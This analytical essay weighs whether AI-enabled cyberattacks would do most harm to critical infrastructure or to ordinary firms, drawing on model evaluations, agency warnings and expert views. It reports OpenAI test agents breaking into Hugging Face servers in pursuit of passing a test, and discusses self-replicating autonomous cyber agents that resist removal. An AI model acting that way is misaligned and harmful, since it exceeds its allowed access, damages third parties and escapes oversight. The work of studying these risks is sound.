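# Where AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Would Do the Most Harm: Critical Infrastructure or the Wider Economy

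## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an intrusion into computer systems in which an artificial intelligence model does part of the attacker's work, by searching software for flaws, writing the code that exploits them, or steering the intrusion from one machine to the next. Such work used to take skilled people days or weeks. Analysts disagree about where these faster and cheaper attacks will do the most harm. Some expect the most harm from a few severe attacks on governments and critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity, water, hospitals and payments whose failure would endanger public safety or basic services. Others expect most of the harm to be diffuse economic harm, meaning losses spread over many ordinary firms and their customers.

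The answer affects how defenders spend money and scarce expert time. An engineer who spends a year separating a water utility's pumps from its office network cannot spend that year helping small manufacturers update their software. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide which dangerous abilities to test for, and they have little research to guide them. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) found few published models of how AI skill at hacking would lead to social damage.

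Official warnings support both sides of the dispute. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted, in the headline of *Cyber chief*, AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. In the same month its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in the number of incidents. He blamed old vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both predictions could come true, but anyone setting a security budget would still have to favour one threat over the other.

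### How an attack becomes a loss

Many attacks begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that weakens its security. An attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Halstead and Righetti treat finding flaws and writing exploits as distinct tasks that need different skills. Some exploits turn a low-level account into an administrator's. Some break out of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which a browser, for instance, runs code from websites. Others let an outsider run commands on a remote machine. Attackers often chain several exploits to get the control they want. GovAI uses the term "elite exploit" for the most powerful kind, which remotely takes high-privilege control of widely used software with no action by the victim.

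When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally writes a patch, an update that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Even after a patch comes out, users take days or months to install it, and attackers can still exploit the flaw against anyone who has not. An AI model can look for unknown flaws and can also write exploits for known ones before users install the patch.

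Attackers can also get into a system without an exploit, for example by using stolen or carelessly exposed passwords, and AI systems do this too. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic methods of this kind.

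Once inside, the attacker usually has to spread from the first machine to the ones that matter. A human operator can do this step by step. A worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads without further instruction and can reach victims its author never chose. The effect of the attack depends on the payload, the part of the malicious software that does what the attacker wanted. In ransomware, the payload locks or steals the victim's data, and the attacker demands payment. Other payloads are built for spying or destruction.

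The size of the loss depends heavily on the last step, recovery. A firm with clean, tested backups may lose two days of trade to an attack that would close a firm without them for a month.

Discussions of infrastructure also distinguish information technology (IT) from operational technology (OT). Office IT handles email, invoices and records, while OT consists of the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, circuit breakers and turbines. An attacker who wants to cause a blackout will often enter through IT and cross into OT, and must then understand the physical process well enough to cause harm. Halstead and Righetti argue for studying worms first partly because attacks on critical infrastructure depend on a much broader set of capabilities than the ability to write a powerful exploit. OT tends to stay unpatched for longer than IT, because operators cannot easily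 restart a power station to install an update. A physical service can also stop without any intrusion into OT, if the operator shuts it down because the office systems that support it have failed.

### Who the attackers are

RAND, an American research organisation, grades attacks by operational capacity (OC), a measure of the people, time, money and infrastructure behind a single operation. Halstead and Righetti use this scale and estimate roughly how many actors can reach each level but no higher, counting each state as one actor. Their estimates are based on a small survey, so only the orders of magnitude deserve much weight.

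| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical actor | Actors at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group | 100 to 1,000 |
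| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, one year | Up to $10 million | States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, volume, reach or damage that comes from using AI. Its effect depends partly on how many actors are at each level of this table. If a model gave every OC2 hacker the means of an OC3 criminal group, the new entrants would outnumber the existing OC3 actors by between ten and a thousand to one, on GovAI's ranges. Moving the OC4 states up one level would add at most about fifty actors to the five at the top, though each newcomer could then mount far more capable operations. People who worry about ordinary firms will tend to look at the lower rows, which have the most actors, while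 people who worry about power grids will tend to look at the last two.

An attacker's capacity does not show what it wants. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If that is right, where AI-enabled attacks would do the most harm depends largely on attackers' existing goals.

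### Two meanings of diffuse harm

People who say that the wider economy will suffer most may mean a steady stream of unconnected attacks, such as a builders' merchant losing its order book to ransomware one week and an accountancy practice losing client data the next. They may instead mean a correlated loss, in which a single attack hits thousands of firms together because they depend on the same software or supplier. One example is NotPetya, a destructive worm that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017. It also did severe damage elsewhere, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that it cost about $10 billion.

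A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be even when their averages agree. Take 100,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million to an attack. The expected annual loss, found by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding up, is

100,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $1 billion.

If the attacks are independent, roughly 1,000 firms are hit in any year. The standard deviation of the total loss is then about $31 million, so nearly every year costs between $0.9 billion and $1.1 billion. If all the firms instead run the same flawed program, so that either all of them are hit or none are, the expected annual loss is still $1 billion, but 99 years in 100 cost nothing and the other costs $100 billion.

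An insurer can price the independent attacks from last year's claims, but several decades without a correlated attack would be weak evidence of safety. Such an attack is part of the tail risk, the portion of a risk that comes from rare and very large events. The wider economy has tail risk as well as infrastructure, so an analyst may think that rare catastrophes account for most of the total harm and still conclude that the most likely catastrophe would spread through ordinary firms' laptops.

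### What AI can do as of December 2026

Statements from 2025 about what AI cannot do in this field are mostly out of date. Halstead and Righetti write that when GovAI ran its survey, between July 2025 and January 2026, leading models were strong at finding vulnerabilities but weak at developing exploits. They date the dramatic improvement to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in preview on 7 April 2026.

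The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports its tests of the preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It used short challenges and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from end to end. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The range had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network, so AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own.

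In April the model failed "Cooling Tower", AISI's range with a focus on OT, though it got stuck in the IT part, which left its skill with industrial equipment largely untested. The failure did not last. A newer version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, as AISI reported in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The same post tracks how long a task the best models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the revised trend, and both scored almost perfectly on the suite's longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them properly. Lyptus Research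 separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder.

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They gave the familiar advice to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse recovery. They addressed leaders across industry and did not rank one sector above another, so either side of the dispute can cite them.

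AI models' cyber capabilities kept rising after the warning. OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one step lower, at "High", but could not rule out Critical for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. SecurityWeek reported that, in OpenAI's tests, Astra scored perfectly on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits, found two zero-days on its own, and chained several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

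Tests by the security company Irregular give some idea of the limits of AI models' cyber capabilities at the time. Its FrontierCyber suite tests whether models can break real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the "Hard" challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for Astra, and on the "Easy" ones from 14 to 63 per cent. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite".

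The newest result, from 1 December 2026, comes from Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI built with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times out of twelve. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, a twentieth of the budget ceiling for a hobbyist on RAND's scale. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution: no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI tested the model with its safeguards switched off. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a corporate network, so the result is strong evidence about office IT but much weaker evidence about turbines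 and pumps.

The safeguards are the main thing stopping a hobbyist from putting that $50 to the same use, which is why open-weight models matter. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run a copy privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the two open models did not get as far.

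Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Mythos became the first model to do so. It was far weaker at writing exploits. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. The lag therefore depends on the skill. If a lag of four to seven months held for the abilities that GPT-6 Astra showed in September, open-weight models would have them in the first half of 2027, but AISI cautions that its figure does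 not predict whether open models will match the jumps that began with Mythos.

Evidence of actual attacks has come more slowly than the test results. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, across several sectors, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used automated tools designed for authorised security testing, and either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. So far, the attacks the NCSC describes have resulted more from ordinary hacking being cheap than from the zero-days that the strongest models can find.

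## The case that infrastructure and government systems are the main danger

Analysts who put infrastructure first can accept that most attacks in any year will hit ordinary firms. They argue that the worst attacks on power, water and government would do far more harm, and that AI is making those attacks easier to carry out. Their case has five premises:

1. Hospitals, payments and most businesses depend on electricity and water, so an outage spreads far beyond the utility.
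2. An attack on the computers that control machinery can break the machinery, and some of it takes years to replace.
3. People can die.
4. A hostile state can use the threat of such an attack to coerce another state in a crisis.
5. Such attacks have been rare because few people had the skill to carry them out, and AI is removing that limit.

The first four points were about as true in 2015 as they are now, so the claim that AI has made infrastructure the main danger depends mostly on the fifth.

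### What a severe attack could do

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers could destroy some of a power grid's transformers by forcing sudden swings in its load. Unlike a wiped server, a burnt-out transformer can't be restored from a backup, and the paper points out that replacing one can take years. At a water treatment plant, attackers could falsify sensor readings so that contaminated water reached homes unnoticed. The paper presents both attacks as possibilities and does not estimate how likely either is.

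Infrastructure also stays vulnerable for longer, partly because it is hard to restart to install updates. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the software's maker may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version, so some flaws stay open for years or even decades. This slow patching gives attackers an advantage as AI gets better at finding flaws. The makers of a web browser can use AI to find a flaw themselves and send out a patch quickly, but if AI finds a flaw in a pump controller that its maker no longer supports, the attacker gains much more from the discovery than the operator does.

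In August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other American agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common type of industrial controller. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies listed equipment damage, safety incidents and "cascading impacts across interconnected systems" among the possible results. Disruption from that summer's attacks on utilities appeared limited, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026).

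Attacks on government systems can do serious harm without breaking anything physical. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) imagine a state that orders an AI agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent wipes the voter records and their backups about a week before polling day, leaving officials little time to rebuild them. The direct cost might be small, but the country might be unable to hold a vote that people trust.

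The coercion premise is mainly about states such as China. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that China built its hacking apparatus "to gain leverage in peacetime and wreak havoc during conflict". In July the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, had rehearsed a crisis over Taiwan with members of Congress. In the scenario, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, China effectively quarantines the island in the summer of 2027 while American intelligence detects preparations for a cyberattack. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations played Beijing. The exercise is weak evidence of what China would do, though it is a good guide to what American planners fear.

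Some specialists doubt that cyberattacks are much use for coercion. A state that threatens to use a hidden foothold in a rival's power grid gives the rival a reason to find and close it. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, makes this argument in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. He thinks a state with a model like Mythos would probably keep quiet about it and use it for spying and for getting into networks in advance. This objection would be weaker if AI could open new footholds faster than defenders closed old ones, because a state could then reveal a few and still have others.

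### Why such attacks have been rare

Even if infrastructure is this fragile, no attacker has crippled a country through it. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, offers an explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), a paper for RAND. He argues that although people have long described cyber weapons as strategic, attackers have almost always used them tactically. A tactical attack helps with a particular task, such as blinding a radar or stealing a set of plans, while a strategic attack has broad and lasting effects on a whole country. In *The End of the Gray Zone*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) would similarly call a cyber weapon strategic only if it could do enduring harm to a rival's vital interests, on a scale and with a reliability that would influence the rival government's decisions.

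Sulmeyer names three constraints that have kept attackers below that level. Attackers struggle to predict an operation's effects with confidence, especially against infrastructure, because each utility has its own mix of equipment and safety systems. Complex classification rules restrict secret information to a few people, which makes it hard to fit a cyberattack into a larger plan. Attackers also struggle to assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale.

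He expects agentic AI, which can pursue a goal with some autonomy, to change all three, but not equally. He thinks the shortage of experts has done the most to prevent strategic attacks, and that AI will expand the strategic potential of cyber operations mainly by easing that shortage.

The supply of expert labour limits how many targets an attacker can hit together, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a team needs three months to get into one utility and learn its equipment, and each foothold lasts a year before an update or a clean-up closes it. The team can then keep about four footholds open at a time, so keeping a hundred open would take 25 such teams. If AI cut the work to three days per utility, one team could keep about 120 open.

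Some evidence suggests that AI is making this kind of labour easier to obtain. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that AI agents let attackers do tasks that normally need teams of sophisticated hackers. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues compared AI agents with humans and reached the conclusion in their title, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). They add that future tests probably need active defenders because AI is now too capable for the simpler settings.

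Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a company that secures industrial systems, told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain specialised devices or study technical manuals before they could attack the devices successfully. Other experts told Sabin that AI was reducing the time and expertise this takes, without fundamentally changing how hackers break in.

AI also changes which targets are worth attacking, because it reduces the labour each attack takes. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that Hendrycks directs, made this point when describing an analysis of American wastewater systems by the Foundation for American Innovation. Each plant serves a small area, so attacking one used to cause too little disruption to justify the work. If AI automates most of the steps, an attacker can target many plants in parallel.

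AI may help less with the difficulty of predicting effects. In the ChinaTalk conversation, Sulmeyer went through the stages of an operation, from reconnaissance to the final effect, and thought AI might help a great deal with staying hidden inside a network and perhaps least with the effect itself. He was discussing data theft, so his remark is limited evidence about attacks on machinery, but an attack on a power station achieves nothing without that last stage. Buchanan was more willing to believe that AI could handle it. He asked whether Mythos could manipulate an industrial controller to cause physical effects, and answered, "The answer might be yes. Or if this one can't, the next one can."

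The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* is more sceptical, arguing that automation adds uncertainty to operations that are already uncertain. State hackers could move faster, but at a higher risk of being caught or of something going wrong. On that view, AI changes sophisticated operations less than simpler ones, whereas the infrastructure argument depends on the opposite.

Bahrami and colleagues reply to a related doubt, that victims of cyberattacks usually recover quickly. They argue that if attackers can disable systems faster than defenders restore them, the damage accumulates, and effects that are reversible one at a time become permanent in practice. A utility that needs two days to restore its control system and faces a new attack every day never catches up. However, the attacker would have to keep finding ways in while the operator disconnects equipment and runs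 what it can by hand.

### Attackers with less to fear from retaliation

States that could black out a rival's cities have good reason to hesitate, but Hendrycks and colleagues worry about groups with less to lose acquiring the same ability. When they wrote in 2025, only highly skilled operatives or states could mount an attack like Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. They argue that AI could let individuals cause disruption that previously required a government. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to be harder to trace. This would make retaliation a weaker deterrent, even against states, and could lead great powers into conflict over an attack when neither can identify the attacker.

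This part of the argument assumes only that some people already want to cause mass disruption but lack the means. Buchanan made the point about terrorists, who have every incentive to be disruptive, whereas North Korea mostly hacks for money. He worried that the American government had made terrorism a low priority while it concentrated on China and other rival states. But neither he nor Hendrycks and colleagues show that terrorist groups would choose hacking over simpler forms of violence once AI made it available to them.

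*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes an AI-enabled cyberweapon that a state could use to suddenly destroy all of a rival's critical infrastructure. The Center for AI Safety made a similar claim in August 2026, when it compared nuclear weapons with AI that could carry out an entire attack on infrastructure without help. No past cyberattack comes close to that scale, so the comparison rests on expected progress in AI.

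### Autonomous weapons that nobody can recall

Dubber and Lazar consider military AI cyber agents, which they define as fully autonomous AI systems that plan and carry out cyber operations. They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because the prospect of social disruption and mass civilian deaths gives a threat its coercive power. Smaller states without nuclear weapons would have another reason to want such agents, because they could set up a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that retaliates if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. This system might deter an enemy beforehand, but once it was running, no threat or negotiation would affect what it did. Dubber and Lazar also expect an arms race to push states into deploying AI cyber agents before fully testing them.

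A military robot that escapes human control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a cyber agent could copy itself to machines in many countries. It could split its model between them and keep spare pieces, so the network would repair itself when defenders removed part of it. Defenders could never be sure they had found every copy. Dubber and Lazar concede that a large model would run poorly when scattered over slow and unreliable connections, but they regard this as an engineering problem that well-resourced states could solve within a few years.

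They also answer three objections. They doubt that autonomous agents are too brittle to work unsupervised, because computer networks are easier for software to interpret than the physical world, and because WannaCry and NotPetya, simple worms that could not adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. They doubt that defenders would notice such large programs moving around, because thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without timely detection. They also doubt that a treaty would hold, because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to verify.

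Worms are good evidence that unsupervised code can do great damage, but they are weaker evidence about infrastructure, since much of the cost of NotPetya fell on commercial companies. When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and they thought its weakest point would be deciding for itself how to achieve its objective. AI models have since attacked whole simulated company networks without help in AISI's tests, but those tests give little indication of whether an agent could keep a scattered network of hidden copies running.

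People now cite a July 2026 intrusion as an attack with no human intent behind it. While OpenAI was testing its agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had no malicious intent and were looking for answers that would help them pass a test. A commentary in Just Security called such incidents "warning shots" because a government that lost control of agents built to attack real targets might end up in a military confrontation.

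### What former officials feared most

In February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Several pointed to water and electricity, according to Axios' *The Big One*. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, feared that adversaries would use AI to get into sensitive systems faster, cut the power and perhaps disable the backups. Sulmeyer worried most about health care, because an attacker could ask a model to pick out vulnerable hospitals and then try to knock them offline. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected an attack on a few targets or one industry, because he thought it would make no sense to use the best offensive resources on everything at once.

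Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most certain. He thought an attack of unprecedented scale was sure to come, perhaps in one year or in five, and named Russia as a possible culprit. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, thought AI was making existing weaknesses worse more than it was creating new ones.

The group tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, pointed out that states know the United States might respond to an attack with more than cyber operations. He raised the possibility that a state that already had access to food or water systems could lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage by mistake. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried that officials would too readily trust an AI system's account of an attack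 and retaliate based on it.

Axios asked about a major attack, so the answers don't compare that danger with the danger from a steady run of smaller attacks. But some of the former officials said a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous if it led to unprecedented data wipes or corporate shutdowns.

### The claims this view needs

For infrastructure and government to be the main danger, these claims need to be true:

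1. A shortage of experts has kept severe attacks rare, more than a lack of motive has. States already employ many skilled hackers, and if they have held back by choice, cheaper skill will change their behaviour less.
2. AI helps attackers control physical equipment and predict the result, as well as get into office networks.
3. The damage lasts for weeks or longer, despite repairs and manual operation.
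4. An attacker can disable many operators together, or disable a few whose failure spreads.
5. Some of those who gain the ability will use it, or will lose control of a system that does.
6. The expected harm is greater than the harm from attacks on ordinary firms.

If AI-enabled attacks cost ordinary firms *D* dollars a year, and a severe infrastructure attack would cost *C*, the infrastructure attack has the larger expected annual loss only if its yearly probability is above *D*/*C*. With invented figures of $50 billion for *D* and $1 trillion for *C*, that threshold is 5% a year, or an average of one attack every twenty years. The threshold is lower if *C* also includes a value for deaths and for concessions that a government makes under threat.

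## The case that losses spread across ordinary firms are the main danger

Analysts who worry most about ordinary firms expect those firms' losses to rise steeply. They think AI will make it profitable for criminals to attack businesses they used to ignore, even if it gives them no new kind of attack.

### When an attack pays

A criminal who wants money has reason to attempt an attack only if

probability of success × expected payment > cost of the attempt.

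Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of extracting $50,000 from a small firm. The attempt is worth $1,000 on average (0.02 × $50,000). If it takes $3,000 of skilled labour, the attacker leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $100, attacking the same firm yields an average profit of $900.

Dividing the cost by the probability gives the smallest payment worth pursuing, which falls from $150,000 to $5,000 in this example. Small firms greatly outnumber large ones, so a lower threshold adds many new targets. If the number of firms able to pay a given sum were inversely proportional to that sum, a thirtyfold fall in cost would increase the number of firms worth attacking thirtyfold, for example from 10,000 to 300,000.

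The victims together lose more than the attacker gains. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 69 per cent of ransomware victims did not pay the ransom, so for every firm that paid, about two others had to deal with an attack that earned the criminals nothing.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give the fullest version of this argument. They think many firms have relied on a form of "security by obscurity", meaning that attackers had too little reason to bother with them. Attacks needed people at many steps, there were too few trained people, and some of them feared prison. A 1 per cent chance of a punishment that an attacker would pay $200,000 to avoid adds $2,000 to the cost of an attempt, enough to rule out the $100 attempt. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken this deterrent too, because investigators identify hackers partly by their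 reused code and working hours, and an attack run by AI may reveal neither.

Attackers also have upfront costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express the value of an attack as

profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit.

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If AI cuts that development cost, obscure programs become worth attacking too. AI may also raise the profit per victim, because it can read stolen files and fit the extortion demand to each firm, which used to take too much human effort.

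Carlini and colleagues add that criminals can tolerate unreliable AI. If a tenth of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the income. A saboteur who needs a particular power station to fail on a particular day has much less room for error.

Published estimates suggest that an attempted attack can already cost less than $100 in computing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an NCSC figure from March 2026 of about £65 for a full attempt at a simulated company network, though no public model completed the whole attack at that time. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype that used about $0.70 of computing per run. Spending more on computing can also replace some of the operator's skill. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI found that giving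 models ten times as much computing on each attempt improved their results by up to 59 per cent and required no technical sophistication from the operator.

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that one run at AISI's 32-step network attack cost about $880. Counting failed runs, each success cost roughly $2,900 to $3,500, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert. That comparison is now out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra reliably solved the harder Zero Energy range, and its quickest run cost about $50. None of these figures include the cost of bargaining with victims or laundering the money.

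### Firms that are slow to defend themselves

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the American government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days.

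Attackers can exploit flaws much faster than firms typically patch them. Emma Surnow writes in CSIS's *Who Pays?* that the time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A firm that takes the median 43 days to patch would be open to attack for about six weeks.

AI can also help defenders, but Murphy and Stone expect weak firms to benefit least. A software maker can use AI to write a patch sooner, which does little for a customer who installs it two months late. AI can also keep track of a firm's machines and monitor its network for intruders, but someone has to fit those tools to the firm's mix of systems and pay to keep them running. Murphy and Stone accept that weak firms will gain indirectly when large suppliers fix their products.

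Even a firm with a security department can fall behind on patching. In March 2017 the US government warned Equifax, a credit reporting agency, about a serious flaw in software it used to build web applications. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems.

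Surnow argues that the heaviest losses from AI-enabled attacks may fall on small firms and firms outside the United States. Large companies offer criminals bigger payouts, but they can also afford the best security. For the first two months after Mythos's release, only about fifty organisations, all in critical infrastructure, could use it. Anthropic later extended access to about 200, most of them multinationals. The first defenders to benefit were therefore the ones that proponents of the infrastructure view worry about most. Even if small firms gained access to a similar model, they might not be able to afford the computing or staff to use it.

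Foreign firms also risk losing access to American AI models on Washington's orders. On 12 June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned off both models for everyone. International users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

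Surnow expects "big-game hunting" (attacks on rich targets for large ransoms) to spread abroad, while small and medium-sized firms may suffer most within the United States. If only large firms can afford security, the expense will keep small competitors out and markets will become more concentrated. Surnow does not measure this effect, and it would be weaker if small firms could hire protection from a company with access to the best models.

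Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds* reports that small and medium-sized firms make up 96 per cent of known ransomware victims. They are an even larger share of all businesses in most countries, so the figure does not show that a small firm runs a higher risk than a large one. But it suggests that obscurity has protected small firms less than the economic argument assumes. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon describing many of these attacks as opportunistic, with victims' stolen passwords or unpatched devices mattering more than their industry or revenue.

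### Many attackers want money

Lowering the cost of attacks increases harm only where someone wants to attack. Far more people want money than want to cause a blackout, so this view expects AI to add the most harm where criminals are already active. In Verizon's data, all breaches of small and medium-sized businesses for which a motive was recorded were financially motivated. Among utilities, espionage was a motive in 71 per cent of breaches and money in 36 per cent, with some involving both.

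These figures leave out sabotage that exposed no data, because Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data reached an unauthorised person. A spy inside a utility may also be preparing for sabotage. Criminals who want money attack critical infrastructure too, and Verizon recorded a financial motive in 99 per cent of health-care breaches.

According to Halstead and Righetti, states rarely seek broad destruction in peacetime because the victims might retaliate, the damage might spread to the attacker or its allies, and the same skills are useful for espionage, which governments tolerate in practice. They are writing about worms, which are hard to control, so an attack on one country's grid would be less likely to harm the attacker's own side. They also expect states to be less restrained during a war.

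States may also gain less from AI because they are less short of resources. Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that states attempting sophisticated attacks already had all the resources they needed, while criminals lacked time and money. They also thought AI models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, which is no longer a safe assumption now that models find zero-days on their own. Their point about resources still has some force, although Sulmeyer argues that even states lack enough experts for large-scale attacks.

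Evidence on how attackers use AI fits the argument from motive fairly well. The NCSC expected AI to improve existing intrusion methods up to 2027, without creating new ones. In Verizon's data, which end in November 2025, less than 2.5 per cent of AI-assisted malware involved uncommon techniques.

The least skilled attackers have motives besides money, though. Halstead and Righetti judge that about a quarter of the major worm attacks from 1998 to 2023 may have aimed at broad destruction, and some hackers seem to have wanted only to show off. If AI made such people more capable, they might choose their targets for reasons other than profit.

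### One flaw in thousands of firms

Firms in unrelated trades often use the same file-sharing server, cloud provider or open-source code. An attacker who finds a flaw in a shared product can reach all of them, for example with a worm. A supplier or other third party was involved in 48 per cent of the breaches that Verizon studied, and in 55 per cent of those at small and medium-sized businesses.

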